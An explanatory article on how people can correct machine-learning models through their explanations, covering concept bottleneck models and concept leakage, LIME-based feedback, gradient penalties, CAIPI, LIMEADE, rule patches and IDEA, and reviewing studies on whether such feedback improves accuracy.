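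With the sparrows, people were right on 88% of the birds for which they changed a concept and 79% of the others. Excluding people who never changed a concept raised average accuracy with editable concepts to 86%, a barely significant advantage over the model's answer alone (p = 0.049). People who made changes may simply have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because the same exclusion made no difference with the emails. But careful people might have had more to gain from looking closely at a bird than from rereading an email. The researchers suggest that corrections work best when people find the task hard but the concepts easy to check, as with a striped chest on an unfamiliar bird.

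### When a true correction makes the prediction worse

Koh and colleagues found one model that got slightly worse when the program replaced its concept scores with the true values. They had trained both parts together and put very little weight on getting the concepts right:

total loss = error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts

With λ = 0.01 on the x-rays, training could improve the answers by adding information to the concept scores that the concepts themselves do not contain. Researchers call this *concept leakage*. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) drew attention to the problem soon afterwards, using the same knee and bird data.

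Leakage can occur even when every concept looks right. Suppose that moderate and severe arthritis both narrow the joint space, so the true value of the concept is 1 in both. During training, the network learns to give moderate cases 0.6 and severe cases 0.95. Both count as "present" if the cut-off is 0.5. The second part of the model can then use the difference:

score for severe arthritis = 10 × (a − 0.8)

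For a moderate case, a = 0.6 gives a score of −2 and a probability of 12%, which is a good prediction. If a radiologist then confirms that the joint is narrow by setting a to 1, the score rises to +2 and the probability to 88%. The new value is true, but entering it erases the extra information that kept the prediction right.

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage as surplus accuracy:

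leakage = max(accuracy with predicted concepts − best possible accuracy with true concepts, 0)

If moderate and severe cases are equally common and have identical true concepts, no model can use those concepts to distinguish them with more than 50% accuracy. A model that is 90% accurate must be getting the other 40 points from other information. In a related test, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, train one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. If the second performs better, they treat that as a sign of leakage.

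### Training models to take corrections

The simplest remedy is to train the two parts separately. Koh and colleagues trained f on the true concepts instead of the network's scores, so it could not learn to exploit anything hidden in those scores. On the x-rays, this version had the lowest error once the program had corrected all ten concepts. Without corrections it did slightly worse than the others, and on the birds it got 24.0% of the species wrong, compared with 19.9% when the two parts trained together. Separate training is therefore a poor choice if users rarely correct anything.

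*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead adds a penalty that limits the extra information in the scores. In simulations, these models became steadily more accurate as a program corrected more groups of concepts. Models restricted to yes-or-no concepts started out much less accurate and improved more slowly over the first few corrections.

When the list of concepts is incomplete, removing leakage deprives the model of information it needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage can be harmless. On the bird photographs with only 22 concepts, several leaky models responded to simulated corrections at least as well as a model with very little leakage. The paper proposes letting the extra information in but keeping it separate from the concepts, and training the model to predict well after someone has corrected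 every concept.

A user shown 50 concepts will rarely correct all of them, so Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied partial corrections in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They proved that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions and still perform much worse after a user changes a concept score to its true value. The second part of the model may have learned to combine a wrong score with the extra information in a way that happens to work. Correcting only the score then produces a combination that this part of the model has not learned to handle. Correcting one of several related concepts can have the same effect.

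Their remedy is a second penalty, which applies whenever one more true correction increases the loss:

penalty = max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

Suppose the first correction raises the loss from 0.30 to 0.45 and the second lowers it to 0.10. Training that considers only the loss after both corrections uses the final 0.10 and does not penalize the earlier increase. The new penalty adds 0.15 for that increase.

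Verghese and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, correcting them in 512 random orders. When they trained only for the fully corrected case, the average loss rose above its uncorrected level at some stage in 91.2% of the orders. Adding the new penalty reduced this to 51.4% and cut the worst average increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78%. Such increases were more common when the concepts left out more of the information needed for the prediction.

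About half of the orders still included a harmful stage, though the remaining harm was very small. The simulated corrections were always correct, so the new penalty does not prepare a model for the mistaken ones that real users sometimes make.

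## Why is an opaque model harder to correct?

An opaque model is harder to correct because the reasons given in its explanation aren't parameters a person can edit. The owner of the email sorter can set the weight on Dave's name to zero, but an ordinary neural network has no such weight, and no layer of named concepts she could correct instead. Its explanation often comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the network, and editing that model doesn't change the network. A program has to translate her correction into a change in the network's behaviour, and can lose part of what she meant.

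### One explanation fits many models

LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, is a common source of such explanations. It makes many copies of a message with random words deleted, records the network's prediction for each copy, and fits a short list of word weights to those predictions. As Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, describe it, LIME looks for the simple model g with the smallest error:

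error = Σ k(x, x′) × (f(x′) − g(x′))²

Here f is the network, x is the message and x′ is one of the copies. k is larger for copies that are closer to the original, so g approximates the network best near this message. g is limited to a few words to keep the explanation readable.

Two different networks can produce the same list of weights. Suppose network A adds 1.8 toward hockey whenever Dave is the sender, and network B does the same unless the message contains "umpire". Dave's message about the tired pitcher doesn't contain that word, and LIME only deletes words, so it gives Dave's name +1.8 in both cases. Changing this weight to zero would require different changes in the two networks, and the explanation doesn't show which change is needed. Lee, Downey and colleagues (2020), in *LIMEADE*, call the relation between opaque models and explanations many-to-one, which means that a program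 cannot simply work backwards from an explanation to a model.

The explanation may also describe the input in different terms from those the network uses. Many networks represent a text or an image as an *embedding*, a long list of numbers, and there may be no single number that stands for the sender. For images, an explanation typically highlights a region. Teso and colleagues give the example of a highlighted red sports car. The viewer can't tell whether the model responded to the colour, the type of car or the presence of any car at all, so someone who marks the region as irrelevant may reject more than they intended.

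Sometimes the explanation misses the fault entirely. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, combined measurements of iris flowers with measurements of breast tumours and trained a network on the result. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, so the network had been using them. Yet the only feature LIME identified as important was a tumour measurement, so a person who relied on that explanation would have found nothing to correct. This may be an unusually hard case for LIME, which works best when it can hide meaningful pieces of an input, such as words.

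### Penalising the wrong reason

Ross and colleagues put the correction into the training process. Their explanation is the network's *input gradient*, which measures how much the output would change if one input changed slightly. The gradient comes from the network itself, without an imitation, though it describes only the network's behaviour very close to one example. Training then minimises this loss:

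loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ ln ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ ln ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the error on the answers, where y is 1 if class k is right for example n and 0 if it is wrong, and ŷ is the predicted probability. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small, a common way to prevent overfitting.

The middle term applies the correction. A is a table in which a person enters 1 if feature j should not matter in example n, and 0 otherwise. The expression beginning with ∂ is the gradient for that feature. Squaring it makes the penalty grow whether the feature pushes the prediction up or down.

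Suppose a network gives Dave's message the same score as the original sorter, +0.3, with the same contributions from his name and "pitcher". Hockey then has a probability of 57%, and baseball, the right answer, has 43%. The error on the answer is −ln 0.43, or about 0.85. The gradient is −0.27 for Dave's name and +0.22 for "pitcher". If the owner has marked only the name, the penalty is λ₁ × 0.27², which is about 0.7 when λ₁ is 10. Training reduces this penalty by adjusting whichever parameters affect the gradient, so nobody has to find where in the network the name's influence lies.

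λ₁ is hard to choose because a network that ignores the correction will still score well on development data that contain the same spurious feature. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is roughly as large as the error on the answers, as in the example.

The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit. In the test images, it was random. Without corrections, the network was right on 99.6% of the training images but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy on the test images rose to about 96%, matching the same network's accuracy on ordinary digits.

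The researchers had planted this fault themselves, so they knew exactly which pixels to mark. Lee and colleagues object that real spurious features are much more complex, and that success on such artificial data does not show that a method will work on real ones.

The penalty may also need many marked examples. In a test with tiny coloured images, two rules fitted the data equally well, and the network always learned the same one. Marking the pixels used by that rule made the network switch to the other, but this took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data. Fifty were enough if every training batch included marked images.

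This method lets a person declare a feature irrelevant, for one example or for all of them, but not make it count twice as much or count toward a particular class, such as baseball. Ross and colleagues penalised large gradients on irrelevant features because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients on relevant ones should be. The method also requires a model whose gradients a program can calculate, and input features that people can judge one by one, which they can rarely do with pixels.

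When nobody knows which features to mark, a program can generate alternative networks. It trains one network, marks the inputs that this network relied on most, and trains another that has to rely on different inputs. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already recovered normal accuracy. An expert could then choose between the networks by their explanations, which may be easier than specifying a correction.

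### Adding counterexamples

Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, changes the training data, so it can work with any model that can be retrained. CAIPI picks an unlabelled message, usually one that the model classifies with low confidence, predicts its folder and shows a LIME explanation. If the folder is wrong, the person supplies the right one. If the folder is right but the explanation includes something irrelevant, the person marks it. CAIPI then makes several copies of the message with the same label, replaces the marked part with other values and retrains the model with the copies included.

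Suppose the model correctly files one of Dave's messages about a goalie under hockey, and the owner marks Dave's name as irrelevant. CAIPI might add three copies of the message, with Anna, Ben and Carla as the senders, all labelled hockey. These copies make the model more likely to recognise hockey from the words. But every message from Dave in the data is still about hockey, so his name still predicts hockey perfectly. That changes only if the owner also marks the sender of a baseball message as irrelevant and CAIPI happens to replace that sender with Dave.

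Teso and Kersting tested the copies on a dataset of 70,000 pictures of clothing with added misleading grey patches like those on the digits. A network trained without corrections classified 48% of the test images correctly. Adding one copy of each training image, with random shades in the patch, raised this to 82% but doubled the size of the training set. With more copies, accuracy passed the 85% that the gradient penalty achieved on the same task. A program made all the corrections, using the known location of every patch.

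The effect of a counterexample depends on the model that learns from it. Teso and Kersting used counterexamples to try to steer two linear classifiers toward one of the two rules in the coloured images. The counterexamples worked well on a classifier whose training favoured using few features. They had little effect on one whose training spread the weight over many features, because that classifier could fit them while still using both rules. Setting the unwanted weights to zero by hand would have removed the unwanted rule from either classifier.

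Like the gradient penalty, CAIPI lets people correct an explanation only by marking something as irrelevant. When a prediction is wrong, they can supply a new label but can't explain why it was wrong.

### Turning advice into examples

LIMEADE lets a person say that a feature in the explanation should count for or against a class, including when the prediction was wrong. It then collects or creates *pseudo-examples* that contain this feature, labels them as the person advised, and retrains the model on them along with the real examples.

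Pseudo-examples that resemble the case the person was looking at can receive more weight, because the advice may hold only for similar cases. Lee and colleagues give the example of "BERT", which names a language model in computer science and a gene in biology. A reader who wants more papers about the language model probably doesn't want papers about the gene.

One recommender of research papers translates a reader's feedback on a term into a training example. When a reader gives a term such as "agents" a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the program finds the 100 papers in which the term is most prominent and averages their embeddings into one artificial paper. It adds this paper to the reader's history as liked or disliked, depending on the rating, and retrains the recommender.

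The average includes everything else that those papers have in common. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, where the first happens to measure how much a paper concerns agents and the second how much it concerns robots. Three papers about agents have the embeddings (0.9, 0.8), (0.7, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.1), so their average is (0.8, 0.5). The reader asked for agents, but the recommender also receives evidence that they like robots. In a linear model with one weight per term, the same request would change only the weight on "agents".

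### What the advice achieved

Lee and colleagues first tested LIMEADE on 20 image classifiers, each for recognising one kind of object, such as a giraffe or a motorcycle. They first trained each classifier on one image that showed the object and one that didn't, and repeated this with 100 random pairs per object. Average accuracy was 66.83%. Adding another pair of images with their labels raised accuracy by an average of 8.21 percentage points, while using LIMEADE with advice about regions of those same images raised it by 9.33 points.

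LIMEADE did better for 16 of the 20 objects, although the difference was statistically significant for only seven. Plain labels were significantly better for one object, scissors. When the classifiers started with ten examples, the researchers found no significant gain from advice. They suggest that the classifiers may already have learned where the objects were, or that the background of an image may help identify the object.

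A program, rather than a person, gave the advice in this experiment. For images that contained the object, it selected the right regions using outlines from the dataset. LIMEADE also searched nearly 20,000 unlabelled images for similar regions and images, while plain labelling did not use them, so part of LIMEADE's 1.12-point advantage may come from the extra images. The researchers also chose LIMEADE's settings using 800 labelled images per object, which someone starting with two would not have.

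The test with people used Semantic Sanity, a public website that recommends computer-science papers. Twenty-one participants each chose a topic and built a feed of papers about it in two versions of the site, with up to ten minutes for each. In one they could only rate papers. The other also showed four terms that explained each recommendation and let them rate those terms. Participants then said which version they preferred on several points:

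| Which version ... | With term ratings | Paper ratings only |
|---|---|---|
| gave more control? | 21 | 0 |
| was more transparent? | 18 | 3 |
| was less likely to miss relevant papers? | 18 | 3 |
| did they trust more? | 17 | 4 |
| was more intuitive? | 9 | 12 |

Everyone felt more in control, but the recommendations did not measurably improve. Participants rated the top 20 papers from each version, drawn from a collection they had not seen while building their feeds, without knowing which version had recommended them. The version without term ratings scored slightly better on two measures of ranking quality, but neither difference was statistically significant.

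Some of the preference may be due to the explanations alone, since the simpler version had none. Lee and colleagues point out that people who trusted the fuller version more had rated about five more terms than those who preferred the simpler one, which suggests that giving advice mattered too, though the second group had only four people. Participants also noticed problems with the translation. All four who commented on the strength of the term ratings said it was too great, and the researchers later reduced it.

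Records from ordinary users of the website gave a more favourable result. Lee and colleagues took 30 feeds whose owners had rated an average of 4.4 terms. They trained recommenders on different numbers of rated papers, with and without the terms, and scored how well each recommender ranked the other papers. A perfect ranking scores 1:

| Rated papers used in training | Without rated terms | With rated terms |
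|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.884 | 0.899 |
| 5 | 0.901 | 0.910 |
| 10 | 0.908 | 0.913 |

The improvement was significant across all three sizes together but not for any one of them. The recommenders with terms had also received more feedback in total. Two rated papers plus the terms did about as well as five rated papers, and five plus the terms did about as well as ten. The terms in a feed therefore helped about as much as roughly three to five extra paper ratings, so rating a term was about as useful as rating a paper. People who can rate terms faster than papers would save time early on, but Lee and colleagues did not find that rating terms worked better than rating a similar number of papers.

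All these models were also easier to correct than a typical neural network. They were linear classifiers that took embeddings from fixed networks, so retraining changed only the classifiers' weights. The experiments show that advice in words or image regions can improve a classifier whose inputs people cannot read, but they do not test whether pseudo-examples can correct a deep network when training changes all its layers.

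### Faithful explanations and useful choices

Semantic Sanity also exposed a conflict that Lee and colleagues call the *explanation-action tradeoff*. The most faithful short explanation lists the terms that contributed most to a recommendation. But if a reader gives "fairness" a thumbs-up, papers about fairness rise in the feed, and "fairness" becomes the main reason each one is recommended. The reader then keeps seeing the same few terms and has nothing new to rate. One participant reported this after a few minutes.

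The researchers therefore made the choice of terms partly random. The chance of showing a term depends on the size of its contribution raised to a power γ:

chance of drawing a term ∝ |contribution|^γ

Take three terms with contributions of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. The table gives each one's chance of being the first drawn:

| Contribution | γ = 1 | γ = 4 | Always the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 44% | 73% | 100% |
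| 1.5 | 33% | 23% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 5% | 0% |

Lee and colleagues chose γ = 4, which favours influential terms but sometimes shows others. In the records of 300 feeds, the first page showed roughly the same number of different terms however much advice readers had given. Showing only the most influential terms would have reduced this variety, especially in feeds that had received a lot of advice.

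Because of this variety, explanations sometimes leave out a reason more important than the ones they show. EluciDebug largely avoided this problem because its model was small enough for all its words to fit in one panel. An interpretable model with thousands of weights would also require a choice about what to show first, but its user could still open the full list and change any weight.

### Placing a rule over the model

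A company may need a correction to take effect before anyone can relabel old data and retrain the model. In *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2022) leave the model unchanged and adjust its answers with a rule. Their example is a bank that approves applicants over 30 who have a master's degree and an income above 50,000. The bank lowers the age limit to 26, but its model has learned from decisions made under the old limit.

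The correction works as follows:

1. A separate program describes the model's behaviour as a set of rules, including the one with the age limit of 30.
2. An employee changes 30 to 26 in that rule.
3. The program stores both versions and works out a change to the input that bridges them. For applicants aged 27 to 30, it could replace the age with 31.
4. When such an applicant meets the other conditions and the model refuses the loan, the program asks the model again with the changed age. If the model now approves, so does the bank.

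Suppose that the three applicants below all have the required income and degree:

| Applicant | Model's answer | Answer with age 31 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 28, has repaid all debts | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Aged 28, recently missed payments | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Aged 25 | Refuse | Not asked | Refuse |

A simple filter that approved everyone who met the edited rule would also have given the second applicant a loan. By running the model again, the program checks whether age was the reason for the refusal and leaves the rest of the decision to the model. The employee only needs to know what changed in the policy and doesn't have to write rules for the model's other inputs.

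A rule patch can express more than a declaration that something is irrelevant, because an employee can edit any of the rule's conditions or change its outcome. But the whole correction has to be written as conditions on the original features, which is easy for age and income but very hard for pixels.

The patch also depends on the model, because the model still produces the final answer. If the bank's model has learned the old age limit partly from applicants' years of employment, replacing only the age may not change its answer. Daly and colleagues assume that edited rules never conflict, and they do not expect the patch to beat a model trained on enough correctly labelled data. According to Teso and colleagues, the results got worse once the desired behaviour differed too much from the model's. FROTE, a related method, instead generates training examples that follow the edited rules and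 retrains the model, and it worked with larger differences.

### Making part of the system readable

Another approach lets people edit part of the system directly. FIND, a debugging tool for text models that Teso and colleagues describe, does this with a neural network's *latent features*, which are internal numbers that the network computes from a text. For each feature, FIND shows a cloud of the words that affect it most. If a spam filter has a feature that responds mainly to "love", a person can switch that feature off so that the network can no longer use it.

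Switching off a feature in FIND works exactly as a direct edit does, because it acts on a real part of the network. But the word cloud is still a post-hoc description of that feature. A feature that responds to "love" may also respond to phrases missing from the cloud, and switching it off removes those responses too. FIND narrows the difference between opaque and interpretable models by giving people exact control, but they still know only approximately what they are controlling.

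He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, apply a similar idea to large language models, and build the editable part outside the network. Their system first has a language model list the factors that matter for a decision, such as an applicant's stable employment or credit history. It then asks how likely approval would be for up to 256 combinations of factors. The language model answers in words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", because its verbal estimates are more consistent than its numerical ones. Finally, the system fits a readable model to the answers, while also estimating what probability each phrase stands for:

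score = α + Σ βⱼfⱼ + Σ γᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ

Each f is 1 if a factor is favourable and 0 if it is not. The β values are the weights of single factors, and the γ values are the weights of pairs, as in the additive models that physicians edited. A logistic function turns the score into a probability. For a new application, the language model reads the description and decides which factors are favourable. If the description doesn't give enough information to decide some factors, the language model fills them in 50 times and the system averages the resulting probabilities.

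To exclude credit history, an expert sets its β to zero and deletes its pairs. In the paper's illustration, this raises the probability of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%. In a comparison, such edits removed all of a factor's effect, while written instructions to a language model to ignore the factor removed between 6% and 43% of it, depending on the model and the style of prompt.

That perfect score follows from the arithmetic and applies only to the readable model. The language model still reads the whole application, including the credit history, when it fills in factors that the description leaves open. It could judge an applicant with old debts less likely to have stable employment, and the excluded information would then affect the decision through that factor. The test could not detect this because it held the other factors constant.

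He and colleagues also had experts try to correct 100 cases that IDEA had decided wrongly, 20 from each of five datasets. The experts set the weights of irrelevant factors to zero or added missing factors, which corrected 38 of the cases. A language model that reasoned step by step corrected 12 when given equivalent feedback in words.

The comparison does not show that the edits made IDEA more accurate overall, because the researchers did not report how many correct decisions the edits would have reversed. Every decision had only two possible answers, so any edit that changed a wrong answer made it right. With its largest language model, IDEA was right in 78.6% of cases on average, or 786 out of 1,000. Correcting 38% of the 214 wrong answers would gain about 81 cases, but accuracy would fall if the same edits reversed more than about 10% of the right ones.

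IDEA makes the final step as easy to edit as an ordinary list of weights, but the language model remains as opaque as before. How much an expert can repair therefore depends on where the mistakes arise. When He and colleagues examined 50 errors from each dataset, they traced 31.6% to misread factors with the largest language model and 58.4% with the smallest. In one case, the text said that an executive had dismissed a proposal without reviewing the data, but the smallest model recorded that the decision-maker had evaluated it thoroughly. An expert could correct that factor for that case, as in a concept bottleneck model, but no change to the final step's weights would stop the language model from misreading similar sentences.

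## Does explanation feedback make predictions more accurate?

Feedback on a model's reasons has made predictions more accurate when the model had only a few labelled examples, or when its training data contained patterns that did not hold elsewhere. Experiments on text classifiers trained on several hundred or more typical examples have found little or no average gain. Many of the studies compared the corrected model only with the original model, which is easy to improve on.

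### What to compare a corrected model with

A fair test of explanation feedback compares the corrected model with one that received the same amount of human effort in the form of labels, and scores both on held-out data. Suppose the owner of the email sorter spends ten minutes adjusting word weights, and its F1 score on held-out messages rises from 0.70 to 0.76. Comparing the corrected model only with the uncorrected one would show that her feedback helped, but not whether spending those ten minutes labelling more messages would have helped more, for example by raising the score to 0.80.

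Researchers usually measure effort by counting labelled examples. Settles (2011), in *Closing the Loop*, argues that the annotator's time is a more reasonable measure, and the choice can change the result. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, found that people took about a fifth as long to judge a word as to label a document. Someone who labels 10 documents and judges 50 words has therefore done as much work as someone who labels 20 documents:

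10 × 1 + 50 × 1/5 = 20

Comparing the word feedback with a model trained on 10 labelled documents would overstate the feedback's benefit by ignoring the time spent on the words, while comparing it with a model trained on 60 would understate the benefit by counting each word as a whole document.

In the EluciDebug experiment, where both groups had 30 minutes, editing words produced better classifiers than plain labelling when the word lists were short, but worse ones with the full vocabulary.

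### A few dozen labelled documents

Raghavan and colleagues worked with *active learning*, in which the program chooses the documents a person labels, usually those whose predicted labels are least certain. They added a question about features, in which the program would show a list of words and phrases after each document and the person would pick the relevant ones.

The researchers first estimated how much feedback on words could help by using an *oracle*, a program with access to the right answers that can pick out the most predictive words. They then asked people to do the same, and people found more than half of the most relevant words. People missed some because they lacked background knowledge. For example, "ct" is a strong sign that a news article is about company earnings, but only to a reader who knows that it stands for cents. In a simulation of active learning, classifiers that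 used people's choices along with document labels learned significantly faster in the early stages than with document labels alone.

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, point out that these classifiers had at most 50 labelled documents. They add that the evaluation had no separate development and test data, which makes it harder to judge how the classifiers would do on new documents.

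Settles built DUALIST, a tool that shows unlabelled documents beside lists of words for each class. When a user assigns a word to a class, the program adds 50 invented occurrences of the word to that class, much as dragging a bar does in EluciDebug. In a simulation on four text collections, an oracle supplied either 90 extra words or 100 labelled documents. The words improved accuracy much more than the documents did on three of the collections. If labelling a word takes a fifth as long as labelling a document, the 90 words would take about as much time as 18 documents.

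On the fourth collection, Reuters news articles, the extra words lowered accuracy. Once the good words ran out, the oracle went on to poor ones, such as "south" for company acquisitions and "proven" for gold. Settles expects people would stop sooner and go back to labelling documents. He also reports that people using DUALIST trained classifiers close to the state of the art within a few minutes.

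The largest of these early tests with ordinary users had 43 participants, none with a background in machine learning. Wong, Oberst and colleagues (2011) first reported it in *End-User Feature Labeling*. Das, Moore and colleagues (2013) analysed the same participants' feedback further in a longer paper with the same main title, so the two papers count as one experiment with people.

Each participant had up to 12 minutes with 24 correctly labeled messages from online discussion groups, six each on computer hardware, things for sale, medicine and space. Participants highlighted any text that seemed typical of a topic, and produced an average of 32 features each. Around 40% of these features were new to the classifier, such as the phrase "space shuttle" or the combination of "cold" with "flu".

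The researchers gave the features to three kinds of classifier: naive Bayes with Settles's invented occurrences, a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes by the widest possible gap, and a method of their own. Their method fits a new model for each message it classifies and gives the most weight to similar training messages. Word labels change which messages count as similar. If a new message contains words that the user assigned to medicine, the training messages about medicine count for more.

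Das and colleagues first tested the classifiers with an oracle's words. The scores are F1 averaged over the four topics:

| Classifier | No word labels | Ten ideal words per topic |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.643 | 0.817 |
| The researchers' own method | 0.652 | 0.777 |
| SVM | 0.635 | 0.749 |

All three classifiers still did significantly better with the participants' features than without any, but some scores were about 10% lower than with a similar number of ideal words. That difference is roughly half of the largest gain in the table.

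Part of the gap arises because the oracle selected its words using the correct labels for the whole collection, including the test messages, which no user could do. Its top word for medicine was "writes", which none of the 43 participants chose. The word probably appears in medical messages because people were quoting each other ("Anna writes:"). If so, it reflects the habits of that discussion group and would be of little use for sorting medical web pages. The participants' words were less predictive on average but closer in meaning to the topics, and a test on messages from the same groups doesn't measure that closeness.

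Wong and colleagues plotted the change for each person and found that some people's features made their classifier worse. The losses were larger with the SVM than with the researchers' own method.

The choice of method mattered even more when the classifiers could also learn from unlabelled messages. One SVM-based method reached 0.809 with ten ideal words per topic, but with the participants' features it did worse than a plain SVM that had no word labels. Another method scored 0.823 with ideal words but came last with the participants' features. A developer who tested these methods only in simulation would have had good reason to choose either one.

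The two papers also show how much the size of a gain depends on the starting score. In 2011, ten ideal words per topic raised the score of the researchers' own method from 0.545 to 0.824 on a selection of Reuters articles, a gain of 0.28. In 2013, on a nearly identical selection, the same method went from 0.774 to 0.844, a gain of 0.07. The final scores are close, so most of the difference between the two gains comes from how well the classifier scored without word labels.

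Neither paper compares highlighting with spending the same amount of time on labelling. The control group in the EluciDebug experiment labelled about one message every ten seconds. At that pace, 12 minutes of labelling would have added about 70 messages, three times as many as the classifiers started with. Sorting into four topics may be slower than sorting into two, but participants would still have had time to add considerably to the training data.

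Highlighting was also slower than the one-fifth figure suggests. If participants used all 12 minutes, each feature took about 22 seconds, because they had to read the messages and find the words themselves, whereas people in the 2006 study judged words that a program had picked out. The experiment with 43 users is good evidence that ordinary people's words contain useful information, but it doesn't show whether labeling messages would have been a better use of their time. In the later LIMEADE records, rating a term was about as useful as rating a paper.

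### Hundreds of labelled documents

Wu and colleagues tested whether people can improve a text classifier that has more to learn from. They found no improvement on average.

The researchers began by studying how people decide which words a model should use. A hundred crowd workers each judged which of 56 words would help a program tell positive film reviews from negative ones. For each word, they saw ten review snippets and two scores, one for a model that used the word and one for a model that left it out. The researchers had invented the scores to create conflicts. For "amazing", the scores were 52 with the word and 94 without it.

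The workers' choices fitted this equation, in which P is how positive or negative a word is in general, ignoring the direction, and S is how much the score favours keeping it. The researchers put both on comparable scales:

log-odds of keeping the word = −1.30 + 1.06 × S + 3.46 × P − 0.62 × S × P

People relied about three times as heavily on what they already knew about a word as on its score. They took longer to decide when the two conflicted.

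In the main experiment, 25 people who had studied machine learning or built models worked with a real classifier, a random forest trained on 400 film reviews. Its features were about 6,460 single words and phrases of two or three words. Another 100 reviews served as development data and 2,500 as test data. Participants kept or removed each of the 56 features that best predicted whether a review was positive. For each feature, the program trained the model with and without it and showed both F1 scores on the development data. On average, participants removed 28 features.

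| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the development reviews | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| F1 on the test reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

Participants saw only the scores in the first row, where their work appears to have added four points. On new reviews, the average score fell by 0.011. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), so the experiment gives no evidence of a benefit but does not establish that the removals did harm. Some participants improved their models on the test reviews, but their scores also went up and down along the way, and the researchers could not find anything that distinguished them from the others.

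The task left little room for improvement. Participants could remove features from the model but not add any or change their weights. They could choose from fewer than 1% of the features, and these were the ones that best predicted the training reviews.

To test whether the result held more widely, Wu and colleagues simulated users who chose features by their meaning, by the development score, or by the mixture of the two that they had observed in the practitioners. Some simulated users deleted features, some replaced single words with longer phrases, and some worked through the misclassified documents one at a time. The researchers tried every combination of these choices with three datasets, three dataset sizes, three learning algorithms and four settings for how strongly training keeps the model simple. They repeated each combination 100 times, for a total of 97,200 runs.

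None of the three ways of choosing features changed test F1 by a detectable amount on average, and neither did any of the three strategies. The size of the dataset made a difference:

| Documents for training and development | Average effect on test F1 | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Gain | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | None detectable | 0.013 |
| 5,000 | Loss | 0.009 |

The standard deviations show that most individual changes were small and shrank as the data grew. The average effect was slightly positive for film reviews and negative for tweets and spam email. Among the three algorithms, the average effect was negative for logistic regression, and there was no clear effect for the other two.

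An improvement over the starting model can be misleading. When the researchers forced the models in these simulations to be extremely simple, choosing features raised the scores, but the resulting models were still worse than models nobody had changed. In a pilot with only five training documents, feature selection also helped on average, but models trained on so little data predicted little better than chance, and some had an F1 as low as 0.35.

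The amount of data affected the final scores much more than the choice of features did. Wu and colleagues suggest that labelling more documents may therefore be a better use of people's time, though they did not give a second group of participants the same 17 minutes to label reviews.

They also limit their claim in several ways. Their experiments covered only one kind of correction, keeping or removing words, and nearly all the tasks were about the tone of a text. The participants had no stake in the model and might have paid more attention to its scores if they had. The simulations took word meanings from a general dictionary, which rates "Oscar" as neutral although it is praise in a film review. The program also carried out each removal exactly, whereas a more cautious method could treat it as a suggestion.

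Wu and colleagues showed participants scores and snippets but not why the model made its predictions, which is the study's most important limit as evidence about correction through explanations. They write that explanations might have led people to make different choices. Their results are strong evidence against choosing words by watching a score, but weaker evidence against removing a word because an explanation shows that the model is misusing it.

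### Training data that mislead the model

In all of these experiments, the test documents came from the same collections as the training documents. Removing a word that helps prediction only within its collection therefore lowers the measured accuracy.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, avoided this problem by testing on documents from a different source. Its classifier was trained to distinguish messages from two online discussion groups, one about Christianity and one about atheism. The names of regular contributors and details in the message headers reveal which group a message comes from but have nothing to do with religion. The classifier was therefore tested on 819 web pages collected on each subject.

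They first cleaned the training data themselves by removing many of the words that would not carry over:

| Classifier | Accuracy on other messages from the groups | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The clean-up lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on familiar messages and raised it by 11.7 points on the web pages. Someone who saw only the results for familiar messages would have chosen the worse classifier for the web pages.

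The researchers then asked crowd workers to do the cleaning. Ten workers each looked at LIME explanations of ten predictions, with ten words in each explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The program trained a new classifier for each worker. Five more workers separately corrected each of those ten classifiers, which produced 50, and another five did the same for each of the 50, which produced 250 in the third round. The workers did not know that the web pages existed.

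Average accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds. A round took 3.6 minutes, so each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of work. The workers largely agreed on which words to remove. Of the roughly 200 words removed along each path, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers. The workers also achieved more when the program picked ten varied predictions that covered many of the classifier's important words than when it picked ten at random.

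No one in this experiment spent the 11 minutes labelling instead. More labels from the discussion groups would probably not have solved the problem, because the contributors' names would have been just as predictive in the new messages. Labelled web pages probably would have helped, but only someone who knows where the classifier will be used, and has examples from there, can supply them. Feature feedback therefore plausibly has an advantage that an equal amount of labelling cannot match, but this is an inference from how the data were built, not a measured result.

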